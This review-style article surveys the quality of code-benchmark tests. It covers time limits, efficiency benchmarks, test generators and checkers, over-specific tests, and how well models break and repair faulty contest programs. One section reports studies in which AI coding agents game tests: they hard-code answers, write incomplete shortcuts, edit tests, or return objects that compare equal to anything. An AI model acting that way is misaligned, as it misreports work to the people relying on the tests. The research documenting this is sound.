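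The DeepMind researchers behind AlphaCode counted slow programs separately from wrong ones. Of the accepted programs they checked in the published version of CodeContests, 4 percent were wrong, or 46 percent if programs that were too slow also count as wrong.

The hardware objection is strong for programs that finish close to the limit. If a program takes 2.1 seconds and the limit is 2, neither a pass nor a failure means much. The objection is much weaker for the USACO loop. At the rate in the table above, a machine ten times as fast would still need four seconds for 40 billion runs. Doubling a machine's speed lets a quadratic program handle an input only about 1.4 times as large in the same time.

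Some evidence also suggests that time-outs carry over from one machine to another. Deng and colleagues ran the programs from UOJ-Bench on their own server, with up to 30 judging processes in parallel, and reproduced the original outcomes. Xu and colleagues had already removed the programs whose results had changed, which made the outcomes easier to reproduce.

Uncertainty about what the setter intended is a weaker reason to ignore time-outs. Contestants can't know what outputs the setter intended either, yet the judge holds them to the problem statement. If the statement allows 200,000 cows and sets a time limit, a program that runs far past that limit on 200,000 cows violates the specification. Most issues for real software state no time limit, so a tester has to argue from how people use the program, and there may be no clear point at which slow becomes wrong.

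### What a longer limit changes

If most of the failing programs had only narrowly missed the time limit, a longer limit would let many of them pass. Sayeedi, Sayeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?*, tried a longer limit on NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every input. One example is deciding whether three colours are enough to colour the points of a graph so that no two connected points match, although the same problem with two colours is easy.

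The tests included small cases, edge cases and large or difficult cases meant to run slowly. Twelve AI models wrote Python programs, which ran under time limits of 1, 2, 5 and 10 seconds. The models were given these limits. Raising the limit from 1 second to 10 increased the average share of problems solved only slightly, from 28.5 to 31.9 percent, and no model gained more than 5.1 percentage points.

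Sayeedi and colleagues conclude that most of the programs were wrong or would not run, rather than merely slow. Their breakdown of the failed tests supports this, with 44.1 percent crashes, 33.2 percent wrong answers and 22.7 percent time-outs. The small gain from a longer time limit would be weak evidence by itself, because a program that tries every combination of n yes/no choices needs 2ⁿ attempts, so ten times as much time lets it handle only about three more choices. Such a program could be logically correct and still fail the large tests under all four limits.

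### How well models break and repair slow programs

UOJ-Bench shows how models cope with each kind of failure. Of the 1,046 programs with covert errors, the published percentages imply that 650 gave wrong answers, 332 ran out of time and 64 crashed. Xu and colleagues also gave the models 216 programs to repair, 46 of which had run out of time. The models had one attempt at each program. The table shows their success rates in percent:

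| Model | Broke: wrong answer | Broke: time-out | Broke: crash | Repaired: time-out | Repaired: other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-high | 66.31 | 42.47 | 64.06 | 39.13 | 55.88 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 47.54 | 35.24 | 56.25 | 47.83 | 48.24 |
| GPT-5 | 42.00 | 28.92 | 46.88 | 19.57 | 36.47 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 30.46 | 13.86 | 34.38 | 15.22 | 26.47 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.46 | 12.95 | 34.38 | 13.04 | 8.82 |
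| Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.23 | 3.01 | 17.19 | 2.17 | 8.24 |

Every model broke a smaller share of the slow programs than of the others. GPT-5.2-high's success rate was nearly 24 percentage points lower on programs that timed out than on those that gave wrong answers. Excluding the slow programs would raise its overall success rate from 58.6 to 66.1 percent, so a benchmark that leaves them out is easier.

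Xu and colleagues explain the difficulty by saying that time-outs usually call for a better algorithm. That is a reasonable explanation of why slow programs are hard to repair, but a model can break one without finding a better algorithm. To do so, it must find which part of the code can become slow, work out what data triggers the slowdown, and write a generator that produces such data at close to the maximum size. By contrast, a few characters of input are often enough to expose a wrong answer. A slow program may also finish just within the time limit, in which case the model gets no credit for finding the right weakness.

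The results for repair are less consistent. Gemini 3 Pro Preview repaired 22 of the 46 slow programs and 82 of the other 170, almost the same share. GPT-OSS-120B repaired a slightly larger share of the slow programs than of the others, but only six slow programs in total. With so few slow programs, a difference of several percentage points could easily be due to chance.

The slow programs in this set may also be easier to repair than most, because Xu and colleagues kept only programs whose authors had fixed them with small changes. The models also had to keep their changes small, but this limit seldom caused Gemini's failures. Gemini exceeded it on five of the 46 slow programs and eight of the 170 others.

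### Benchmarks of efficient code

Some benchmarks measure the speed of model-written code as well as its correctness. They usually run the model's program and a reference solution on the same machine and compare the times, which depends much less on hardware than a limit in seconds does. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) reports that on EffiBench, which uses problems from LeetCode, the programs of 42 models were generally slower than the reference solutions. The same was true on EffiBench-X, a later version in six programming languages, with larger gaps in Java, C++ and Go than in Python, Ruby and JavaScript. A third benchmark, Mercury, compares a program's speed with that of earlier LeetCode submissions and gives faster programs more credit.

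Le and colleagues examined whether such benchmarks can detect fast code. They took 1,538 Python tasks from EffiBench, Mercury, Enamel and EvalPerf, each with an ordinary solution and one that the benchmark's designers present as faster. They ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmark's own tests and used a statistical test to distinguish real differences from noise. The supposedly faster solution was measurably faster in only 94 tasks, or 6.11 percent.

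They then read the code for 308 of the tasks that had shown no difference. In 99 of them, the second solution contained no change that could affect speed. In one task from Mercury, it only reordered some `if` conditions. EffiBench's faster solutions came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early model, which may explain some of these cases. In the other 209, the second solution used a better algorithm or data structure, but the tests were too easy to show it. Many of the tests came from benchmarks of correctness, whose designers had no reason to include demanding inputs.

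The benchmarks also did little to reduce noise. Running times vary with whatever else the computer is doing, and specialists commonly recommend at least 30 runs. EffiBench and Mercury ran each program once, EvalPerf five times and Enamel six, so small differences are hard to interpret. In one comparison that Le and colleagues cite, the reference solutions averaged 74.16 milliseconds and DeepSeek-V3's programs averaged 75.64. GPT-4 Turbo's programs averaged 147.95 milliseconds, and that larger gap is far less likely to be noise.

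Le and colleagues had AI models write inputs meant to put a heavy load on the slow parts of the code, run them and repair the ones that failed. Among 1,345 tasks that had previously shown no difference, the new tests distinguished the faster solution in 323 when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote them and in 342 when GPT-4o did, about a quarter each. For the rest, either the inputs were still too easy or the improvement was too small to matter. The finding that models write slower code than people may therefore be right, but these benchmarks are weak evidence for how large the gap is.

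Other benchmarks need a time limit only to stop programs that would run for ever. *PROBE* (2026) sets a separate limit for each problem and programming language, equal to three times the slowest reference solution's time on its longest test. This adjusts the limit to the machine, and the paper notes that stricter limits may not be practical when the organisers do not control the hardware. But if all the tests are small, changing the multiple will not expose a quadratic program.

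*TRACE* (2025), which measures the speed of code that models translate from one programming language to another, uses more carefully built inputs. The benchmark's 568 problems originally had ten small tests each, according to *TRACE* (2026), a later version of the paper. To produce larger inputs, a model writes programs that generate them, because it can't write out a list of a million numbers itself. The benchmark keeps an input only if reference solutions in C++, Java and Python all run on it without crashing and give the same output. It then measures the reference solutions' time and memory use, and shows the model the generators that produced the most demanding inputs to help it write generators for more demanding ones.

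This method finds inputs that are hard for the reference solutions, but different inputs may be hard for a badly designed program. In the tree problem, a good reference solution takes about n steps on any tree with n nodes. A search guided by the reference solution's running time would favour large trees, but not particularly chains, so it could miss the one shape that exposes the slow program.

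## Whether tests can be made stricter without rejecting correct code

Adding tests can expose more covert errors, but a program must pass every test to be accepted, so a single defective test can make the suite reject correct code. If each test independently had a 1 percent chance of being defective, a suite of 98 tests would have about a 63 percent chance of containing at least one defective test.

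### Illegal inputs and wrong expected outputs

Some tests are defective because their input breaks the rules of the problem. Suppose a program must put a list of tasks in an order that respects their dependencies, and the rules exclude circular dependencies. A correct program doesn't have to handle them, so it may crash or run forever if a test includes one.

Other tests use legal input but reject correct output, either because the expected output is wrong or because the judge accepts only one of several right answers. One problem in LiveCodeBench gives a number N and asks for two positive integers, A and M, such that N is the smallest positive integer n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. A program can always print A = N + 1 and M = N², because (N + 1)ⁿ − 1 equals nN plus a multiple of N², so N² divides it exactly when n is a multiple of N. For N = 1 the program prints 2 and 1, but the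 benchmark accepts only 20250126 and 1. *EVILGENIE* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) reports that nine of 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems had tests that were too narrow or contradicted the problem statement.

Such defects were far more common in CodeContests, DeepMind's collection. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) checked the collection's 1.18 million generated tests and found that a third had inputs that broke the rules of their problems. DeepMind had required 30 correct solutions to agree on each test's output, but this did not remove the invalid tests, because programs can also agree on an invalid input. For more than 4,000 of the 10,166 problems examined, the tests accepted at most a tenth of the correct programs and rejected at least nine-tenths of the wrong ones. These tests would have looked excellent if measured only by how many wrong programs they rejected.

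### Building generators, validators and checkers

To replace these tests, Wang and colleagues had an AI model write a validator, a checker and a generator for each problem. The generator produces inputs of a chosen size and kind. If the validator finds an illegal input, it reports which rule the input broke, and the model corrects the generator.

The validator can be wrong too. Wang and colleagues run it on the sample inputs from the problem statement, which exposes some validators that are too strict, but they have no automatic way to find one that omits a rule. An example validator they publish is for a problem in which no two countries on a map may overlap. Its overlap function looks for borders that cross and for corners that lie strictly inside another country. Two identical squares in the same place have neither, so the function reports no overlap.

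*AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests validators more thoroughly and, like CodeHacker, looks for ones that are too strict or too loose. A model writes 10 legal inputs and 30 narrowly illegal ones, then three validators, and the system keeps the validator that classifies the most inputs correctly. It chooses checkers in a similar way. However, if the model misreads a rule, it may mislabel the inputs and make the same mistake in all three validators.

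About a quarter of Codeforces problems have several right answers, so each needs its own checker. Wang and colleagues test each checker by giving it the sample output as the program's answer. The most common fault they observed was a checker rejecting a right answer, and this test can't reveal that fault when the rejected answer differs from the sample.

HardTests, the collection that He and colleagues built with HARDTESTGEN, covers 26,600 problems and uses several kinds of input:

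- small inputs that a model writes directly, in imitation of the samples;
- random inputs from the permitted range or, for problems with answers such as "yes" and "no", random inputs for each answer;
- inputs designed to break likely mistakes, for which the model first describes several faulty solutions and the situations in which they would fail.

GPT-4o wrote the generators, validators and special checkers at an average cost of $0.23 per problem.

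### Agreement between solutions as an oracle

Each input also needs an expected output. To get these, He et al. run up to eight human solutions on all the inputs for a problem and accept the outputs if two solutions agree on more than 90 percent of them.

New problems have no human solutions, so *UniCode* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has models write a slow program that tries every possibility, along with several faster ones. It discards any fast program that disagrees with the slow one on small inputs, then uses the majority answer of the remaining fast programs for large inputs. If there is no majority, another model chooses between the two most common answers or the system drops the input. In the paper's evaluation, the resulting tests accepted 94.5 percent of valid solutions and rejected 86.0 percent of invalid ones.

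A vote among programs is most reliable when they make mistakes independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether programs written separately do so. Students at two universities, without working together, wrote 27 programs to the same specification for a simple missile-defence problem. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

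Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

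A vote among all 27 programs would have been right every time, since at least 19 were right on each input, but a vote among three could be wrong whenever two shared a mistake. Similarly, in the AtCoder audit, a larger pool outvoted the eight reference solutions on one problem. Solutions from a single AI model may be even less independent than the students' programs.

### Measuring both kinds of mistake

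Wang and colleagues tested their test suites on 1.72 million contest submissions. They counted the problems on which a suite accepted at least 90 percent of the correct programs and rejected at least 90 percent of the wrong ones. The new collection had almost twice as many such problems as the old one when it used about as many tests per problem. It had over 80 percent more such problems when it used a quarter as many tests.

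They give these results as charts, without overall averages. Zhou and colleagues later compared several collections on 7,538 problems, using 195,988 human submissions, half of which were correct. One collection, TACO, contains inputs that a language model wrote directly.

| Tests | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 53.7% | 92.3% |
| CodeContests+ | 68.4% | 91.4% |
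| TACO | 73.1% | 88.5% |
| HardTests | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| AutoCode | 85.9% | 96.3% |

AutoCode did better than the others on both measures, so in this comparison catching more errors did not require rejecting more correct programs. But AutoCode's developers ran the comparison, and they report a much lower acceptance rate for correct programs under HardTests than He and colleagues, who found in their own evaluation that HardTests accepted 93.0 percent of correct human programs. The two teams used different problems, and perhaps different time limits or checkers.

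On AI-written programs for 720 recent Codeforces problems, AutoCode wrongly rejected 1.2 percent of the correct programs and wrongly accepted 1.3 percent of the incorrect ones. GPT-5 generated these tests, while an older model, o3, generated the ones in the table. Zhou and colleagues could not run the rival methods on the newer problems.

He and colleagues added harder inputs to the same suites, which gives more direct evidence on whether stricter tests reject correct code. The table compares the small inputs alone with the full suites, in percentages averaged over four levels of difficulty.

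| Author of the programs | Correct programs accepted: small inputs | Correct programs accepted: full suite | Accepted programs that were correct: small inputs | Accepted programs that were correct: full suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 92.3 | 91.7 | 42.4 | 79.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 97.2 | 95.4 | 53.1 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4o | 97.7 | 96.5 | 80.9 | 93.2 |
| People | 94.2 | 93.0 | 62.7 | 79.1 |

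The harder inputs caused the suites to reject between 0.6 and 1.9 percent more of the correct programs, but they raised the share of accepted programs that were correct by 12 to 37 percentage points. That tradeoff is worthwhile for most purposes. On the hardest problems, though, 44 percent of the 7B model's programs that the full suites accepted were still wrong.

### Training on better tests

When developers train a model by rewarding programs that pass tests, mistakes in the tests reward wrong code or penalise correct code. He et al. trained two copies of the small model Qwen3-4B on the same roughly 5,000 problems, one with TACO's tests and the other with HardTests, then evaluated both on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

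On the first try, the original model solved 38.5 percent of the problems, the TACO copy 37.0 percent and the HardTests copy 39.4 percent, so neither copy differed much from the original. With ten tries per problem, the HardTests copy solved 64.8 percent, compared with 57.1 percent for the TACO copy and 56.2 percent for the original. Its lead over the TACO copy is about eight problems, which is encouraging but could be partly chance.

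In another experiment, copies of the model were trained on different sets of its own past solutions. The copy trained on solutions that passed HardTests had a first-try success rate of 36.0 percent, compared with 34.0 percent for the copy trained on solutions that failed and 32.8 percent for one trained on a random mixture. Test quality can't be the whole explanation, because the mixture gave a worse result than the failed solutions alone. All three copies did worse on the first try than the original model.

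Wang and colleagues found small gains when they trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B. Its LiveCodeBench scores were higher than after training on the old CodeContests, by 0.7 percentage points on easy problems, 2.6 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones.

### Tests tied to one solution

Expected behaviour is harder to determine in real software, where few issues state every requirement. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 patches judged correct, 45 of which used different code from the developers' patches. Some of the 45 changed a different part of the program. A test that depends on the structure of the developers' patch could reject such patches.

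The automatic steps in SWE-ABS for loosening tests tied to the reference patch missed some of them. Yu, Cao and colleagues inspected all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks by hand and found 53 with added tests that were still tied to it. They corrected these tests before publishing their main results. They call this a false-negative rate of 10.6 percent, but that figure is the share of tasks with a defective test. The share of correct patches rejected could be higher or lower.

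Developers also write over-specific tests. For the audit that led OpenAI to abandon SWE-bench Verified, engineers reviewed 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each task. They found serious defects in 82 of them, or 59.4 percent:

- In 49 tasks, the tests required particular implementation details. One test imported a function by a name that the issue never mentioned, so a working patch that used another name would fail.
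- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for features that the issue had not requested.
- The other seven had miscellaneous defects.

OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the defect rate across the whole benchmark is probably lower than in this sample. But the 82 defective tasks alone are 16 percent of the benchmark's 500, and reviewers had approved all of them in 2024, when one of their main jobs was to find unfair tests.

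Models that write a whole suite from a description make this mistake much more often. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, asked models to write tests for the 164 HumanEval tasks without showing them a solution. They ran the tests on 1,560 programs that had passed EvalPlus's stricter tests and 904 that had failed them. Suites by four Qwen2.5 models accepted 19 to 42 percent of the correct programs and rejected at least 94 percent of the wrong ones. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, GPT-5.1's suites accepted 36 percent of the correct programs and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted 44 percent.

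On 80 of the tasks, reasoning raised the share of correct programs that passed Claude's test suites from 49 to 79 percent. For GPT-5.1's suites, the share fell from 39 to 32 percent, a drop that could be due to chance.

To find out why generated suites reject correct code, Chen and colleagues examined 164 suites written by the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Of these, 115 ran properly but rejected the reference solution because an expected result was wrong. The researchers replaced each wrong value with what the reference solution returned. The number of suites that accepted the reference solution rose from 34 to about 113, and those suites still rejected about 95 percent of the wrong programs. The model had therefore chosen useful inputs but miscalculated the expected results. Most contest test builders avoid this problem by using trusted programs to calculate the outputs.

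Every suite that still failed contained an invented requirement, which no calculation can correct. An example is requiring the function to report an error on an input the description never mentioned.

A simpler remedy is to discard any test suite that rejects a program known to be correct. For the four Qwen models, this cut the false rejection rate from between 58 and 81 percent to about 5 percent or less, but it left only 20 to 39 percent of the suites. The remaining suites also falsely rejected programs by unrelated models more often. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the rate rose from 1.0 to 6.4 percent, which suggests that the tests depended on patterns particular to the Qwen family's code.

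### Code fitted to the visible tests

Even a fair test suite is less useful once the programmer can see it, because code can pass by fitting the tests instead of solving the problem. Gabor and colleagues gave AI coding agents the 154 LiveCodeBench problems and most of the tests, held back up to ten tests per problem, and reviewed suspicious solutions by hand.

On the 145 problems with fair tests, outright cheating was rare. Codex with GPT-5 hard-coded answers to particular tests on 0.7 percent of them, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 on 2.1 percent, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro on none. Claude Code also wrote incomplete shortcuts on 20.7 percent. One searched every possibility when n was 3 or less and printed 0 for anything larger, on the assumption that most large tests had that answer.

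On the nine problems with defective tests, the agents hard-coded answers in four, three and two cases respectively. Nine problems are too few to give a reliable rate, but the increase makes sense because a correct program could hardly pass some of these tests without hard-coding the answers.

Fourteen solutions passed the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. Seven contained cheating, three were incomplete shortcuts, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an edge case. Gabor and colleagues were looking for cheating, so they treat those four as false alarms, but the programs were still wrong.

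Three of Claude's shortcuts also passed the hidden tests. The hidden tests were a random sample from the same suite, so they had the same gaps as the visible ones. Held-out tests detect code fitted to particular inputs much better than code fitted to the kind of input most common in the suite. A GPT-5 judge that read the code caught every known case on the problems with fair tests and raised one false alarm, but there were only 12 confirmed cases across all the problems.

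*IMPOSSIBLEBENCH* measures the same tendency by changing tests to contradict the task, so that no correct program can pass. For example, an expected answer might be changed from 2 to 3. The instructions tell the agent to stop and report a faulty test. GPT-5 still passed 76 percent of the altered SWE-bench tasks, but only 2.9 percent of the altered LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests, while others recognised specific inputs, counted how often the tests had called a function, or returned an object that compared as equal to anything.

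Cheating depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. On a version of LiveCodeBench with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92 percent under a loose prompt to 1 percent under the strictest. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating on SWE-bench, but it also lowered the agents' scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing the tests, but agents could still tailor their code to specific tests. All the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates may not apply to current ones.

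### Suites that grow and scores that stay comparable

Adding tests improves a benchmark, but its new scores cannot be compared directly with its old ones. SWE-ABS lowered the scores of the leading systems on SWE-bench Verified, although their patches had not changed. A new system that scores 70 percent on the stronger tests could easily be better than one that scored 75 percent on the original tests.

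Keeping or dropping even a few doubtful tests can change the scores. If Yu, Cao and colleagues had left out the 53 tasks with over-specific tests, the average score of the top 30 systems would have fallen by 11.2 percentage points instead of 14.6.

The organisers can make old and new scores comparable again by running the new tests on every old program, as UOJ does after a successful hack. This works only if they have kept the programs, and it takes a lot of computation when there are many. They cannot update scores that companies published without the underlying code.

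Another option is to freeze numbered versions of the tests. CodeContests+ has five versions, which average from 25 to 98 tests per problem, and its generators produce the same inputs from the same commands on any computer. Researchers who use the same version can compare their results directly, but those who stay with an old version also keep its known gaps.

New tests can also be unfair to older systems if testers design them to break those systems' programs. A newer system that makes just as many mistakes, but different ones, would lose fewer points. SWE-ABS reduces this risk by basing its faulty patches on the reference solution instead of the patches of the systems it ranks.

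## Whether hidden errors are harder for models to find

Errors that a good test suite misses may also be harder for an AI model to find. Xu and colleagues tested this with UOJ-Bench by giving models one set of programs with overt errors and another with covert errors.

### Two sets of faulty programs

The covert set comes from programs that UOJ users had hacked by 15 September 2025. Xu and colleagues removed programs that relied on randomness, no longer ran out of time, contained leftover debugging code, or came from users who had hacked their own code for fun. They kept at most ten programs per problem, which left 1,046 for the models to break.

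The repair task uses 216 hacked programs, at most five per problem, whose authors later submitted a nearly identical version that passed every test.

The overt set comes from programs that scored at least 60 points on UOJ without earning full marks. Here too, the author had to have submitted a nearly identical version that passed. The researchers randomly drew 500 of about 10,000 such pairs for repair. UOJ does not allow hacks on the problems that 21 of these programs were written for, so the models had 479 overt programs to break.

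In both tasks, the model received the problem statement and the program, and was told that the program was faulty. To break the program, the model wrote a short Python script that printed an input, which UOJ judged like any other hack. To repair it, the model wrote a patch that changed at most 10 percent of the code, and the patched program had to pass the standard tests and all the inputs from earlier hacks. Each model had one attempt and could not run any code.

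### The gap in the original results

The table shows the percentage of programs that each model broke or repaired, and the gap between the two sets in percentage points. GPT-5-high is GPT-5 set to reason for longer.

| Model | Broke: overt | Broke: covert | Gap | Repaired: overt | Repaired: covert | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 61.38 | 44.17 | 17.21 | 53.60 | 48.15 | 5.45 |
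| GPT-5 | 51.77 | 38.15 | 13.62 | 41.40 | 32.87 | 8.53 |
| GPT-5-high | 50.73 | 36.90 | 13.83 | 43.80 | 38.89 | 4.91 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 45.93 | 28.20 | 17.73 | 32.20 | 26.85 | 5.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.29 | 25.43 | 14.86 | 26.20 | 24.07 | 2.13 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 31.11 | 20.17 | 10.94 | 20.20 | 9.72 | 10.48 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 12.11 | 8.99 | 3.12 | 16.60 | 6.94 | 9.66 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 7.31 | 5.64 | 1.67 | 3.60 | 3.70 | −0.10 |

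All eight models broke a larger share of the overt programs than of the covert ones. Gemini's gap of 17 percentage points is too large to be chance. The gap in repair is less consistent. GPT-OSS-120B repaired covert programs at only about half the rate of overt ones, but Gemini's repair rates differ by 5 points, which could be chance with only 216 covert programs.

The models did slightly better in the paper's tables than its introduction and abstract suggest. According to the introduction, every model scored below 60 percent on the overt sets, but Gemini broke 61.38 percent. Xu and colleagues write in the abstract that even the strongest models fail to find the errors in more than half of a set of hacked programs. That is true of the eight models above, but the appendix includes a ninth, GPT-5.2-high, and the percentages there imply that it broke about 59 percent of the covert programs and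 repaired about 52 percent.

Claude Opus 4.5 probably scored low because it ran with little step-by-step reasoning. It wrote an average of 1,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each covert program it tried to break, while Gemini wrote 20,900. When Shi and colleagues switched off reasoning in DeepSeek V3.2 in their own experiment, the share of programs it broke fell from 64.8 to 23.8 percent.

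### Other explanations for the gap

Xu and colleagues conclude that errors in seemingly correct code pose a "much higher reasoning barrier" than errors that ordinary tests expose. But they did not match the two sets of errors by problem or difficulty, so the sets also differ in other ways.

Every overt program had a small fix, but most of the covert programs in the breaking task were not required to have one. Small slips might be easier to find than a wrong algorithm, but the paper's figures suggest that this difference explains little of the gap. Gemini broke 99 of the 216 covert programs with a small fix, or 45.8 percent, hardly more than the 44.17 percent it broke in the whole covert set.

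Difficulty could explain much more. Xu and colleagues sorted the problems into four levels, from the opening problem of a beginners' contest to the last problem of the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI). The table shows Gemini's results at each level, with the numbers of programs calculated from the published percentages.

| Difficulty of the problem | Covert programs | Share Gemini broke | Share of problems Gemini solved |
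|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 33 | 87.9% | 94.4% |
| Medium | 196 | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Hard | 378 | 45.2% | 46.9% |
| Ultrahard | 439 | 31.4% | 18.6% |

More than three-quarters of the covert programs are in the two hardest of the four difficulty levels. If the set had been split evenly among the levels, Gemini's success rates would have averaged 57 percent, only about 4 points below its score on the overt set. The published success rates by difficulty cover only the covert set, so they can't be used to calculate the gap between overt and covert programs of equal difficulty.

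Whether a problem has one right answer or several also matters. Gemini broke 46 percent of the covert programs on problems with one right answer but only 28 percent on problems with several, where an attacker has to find an input for which the program's answer is wrong, not just different from the reference solution's. A different share of problems with several right answers in the overt set would also affect the comparison.

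Even a perfectly matched comparison might show a gap that has nothing to do with reasoning. Suppose a suite has 20 random tests. An error that affects 10 percent of inputs will survive the suite about 12 percent of the time, while an error that affects 1 percent will survive about 82 percent of the time. The errors that survive are therefore mostly ones that affect few inputs, and an attacker who picked inputs at random would also be less likely to expose them.

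An earlier benchmark gives weak evidence against a steady increase in difficulty. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 programs that had failed on Codeforces with wrong answers, excluding those that random tests could easily break. For the two best models, there was no clear link between the number of tests a program had passed before failing and the models' chance of breaking it. On programs that had passed all the organisers' tests before someone hacked them, the success rate was about 4 percent. But the best model broke only about 9 percent of the whole collection, which is too few successes to reveal a trend unless it was strong. Xu and colleagues count only 42 programs with covert errors in the collection.

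### The October 2026 rerun

In October 2026, Deng and colleagues gave the same overt and covert programs to newer models, with a slightly different task. The models did not know that the programs were faulty. They first had to decide whether to accept or reject each program, and they submitted an input only if they suspected an error. The change made little difference to GPT-OSS-120B, the only model in both experiments. It broke 29.09 percent of the overt programs and 20.07 percent of the covert ones, compared with 31.11 and 20.17 percent in the earlier experiment.

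A model can fail by accepting a faulty program without attacking it, or by attacking it with an input that does not work. The next table separates these two failures. All figures are percentages. None of these models could run code.

| Model | Broke: overt | Broke: covert | Attacked: overt | Attacked: covert | Attacks that worked: overt | Attacks that worked: covert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
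| GPT-5.5 | 78.71 | 77.01 | 91.65 | 89.05 | 85.9 | 86.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.04 | 67.06 | 84.97 | 75.32 | 90.7 | 89.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 65.34 | 57.33 | 87.47 | 84.35 | 74.7 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.15 | 38.94 | 73.49 | 71.74 | 69.6 | 54.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 46.76 | 30.95 | 75.16 | 70.65 | 62.2 | 43.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29.09 | 20.07 | 83.23 | 83.12 | 35.0 | 24.1 |

The gap has nearly closed for GPT-5.5, whose overt and covert scores differ by 1.7 points. That difference could easily be chance. In the original experiment, just giving Gemini the problem statements in Chinese instead of English lowered its covert score by 3.25 points.

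Claude Opus 4.8 still has a gap of 10 points, mostly because it accepted more of the covert programs. When it attacked a covert program, it succeeded nearly as often as it did on overt ones, so its main difficulty was noticing that there was an error. If it had attacked both sets equally often, with the same success rates, the gap would have been about 1.4 points.

The weaker models show the opposite pattern. DeepSeek-V4-Pro attacked almost the same share of overt and covert programs, but 70 percent of its attacks on overt programs worked, compared with 54 percent on covert ones.

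A model that rejected every program would attack every faulty one, so a high attack rate does not always show that a model can tell faulty programs from correct ones. Deng and colleagues' USACO programs include correct ones, which can be used to measure how often each model rejects a program by mistake. On the harder USACO problems, GPT-OSS-120B rejected half of the correct programs, Claude Opus 4.8 rejected 32 percent and GPT-5.5 rejected 20 percent. GPT-5.5 also attacked more of the faulty programs than Claude did.

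Every model in the rerun wrote more text on average for the covert programs, by between 9 and 30 percent. Covert errors may take more work to find, but the models would also have written more if the covert programs came from harder problems. The rerun does rule out a fixed barrier to finding covert errors, because the programs had not changed and GPT-5.5 broke about the same share of each set.

### Repeated attempts, feedback and tools

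Scores from one attempt understate what a model can find if it may keep trying. Gemini 3 Pro Preview broke 93 of 100 covert programs when Xu and colleagues allowed it up to 100 attempts at each, and it repaired 41 of 50. They write in their introduction that repeated attempts raise success "above 90%" without separating the two tasks, but the repair rate was 82 percent.

These results also show that some programs are much harder to break than others. If Gemini had a 44 percent chance of breaking any program on each attempt, five attempts would break about 95 percent of them, and 100 attempts would break practically all. Seven programs survived, so Gemini's chance on those must have been far lower. Some programs that survive repeated attempts, like the one with the zero divisor, fail only on very specific inputs. Others use randomised shortcuts that even experts find hard to exploit.

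Xu and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-120B over ten rounds and found that feedback on failed attempts hardly helped it break programs but helped it a great deal in repairing them. They conclude that breaking code depends more on trying many different ideas, while repair depends on refining one.

The two kinds of feedback were not equally useful, however. After a failed attack, the model was either told that its input was illegal or shown the target program's output, which was acceptable. After a failed repair, it could see the input of a test that the program still failed. The judge was therefore giving the repairer a counterexample, which is what the attacker was trying to find. This difference in feedback could explain the different results even if the two tasks were equally suited to gradual refinement.

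Feedback did help in a related task. *SWE-Test* (2026) tests whether models can predict inputs that make real C and C++ programs reach a target function and satisfy a target condition. Across seven set-ups of Claude Code, feedback raised the average success rate from 19.3 to 36.4 percent. A stated target probably makes feedback more informative, because a failed input can still show how far it got toward the target. An attacker on UOJ doesn't know where the error is, so a failed attack may reveal little.

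Letting a model run code helps more than telling it that an attack failed. Deng and colleagues gave two models a sandbox, an isolated computer where they could run the target program and their own tests. The share of covert programs that the models broke rose from 10.9 to 31.5 percent for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and from 22.0 to 49.4 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Arbiter, a version of the Qwen model with further training, broke 50.7 percent. All three still broke a larger share of the overt programs, by between 7 and 11 percentage points.

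The sandbox also led DeepSeek-V4-Flash to attack fewer of the covert programs, 60 percent compared with 80 percent without tools, but the share of its attacks that worked rose from 28 to 83 percent. The 40 percent it did not attack were also faulty, even though it had been able to test them.

In early 2025, models gained much less from running code. When Sinha and colleagues allowed up to ten runs per program, the success rate rose only from 5.8 to 8.6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and fell from 8.6 to 6.8 percent for OpenAI's o3-mini. They also told models to compare the target with their own brute-force solution. About 30 percent of these searches ended in a false alarm because the model's brute-force solution was wrong.

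### Solving, breaking and repairing

A model that can solve a problem can still miss errors in other people's solutions to it. Xu and colleagues checked this by having the models write their own programs for all 672 problems in the benchmark. Gemini broke 59.7 percent of the covert programs for problems it had solved and 29.7 percent of those for problems it had not. It repaired 67.7 and 33.3 percent, respectively.

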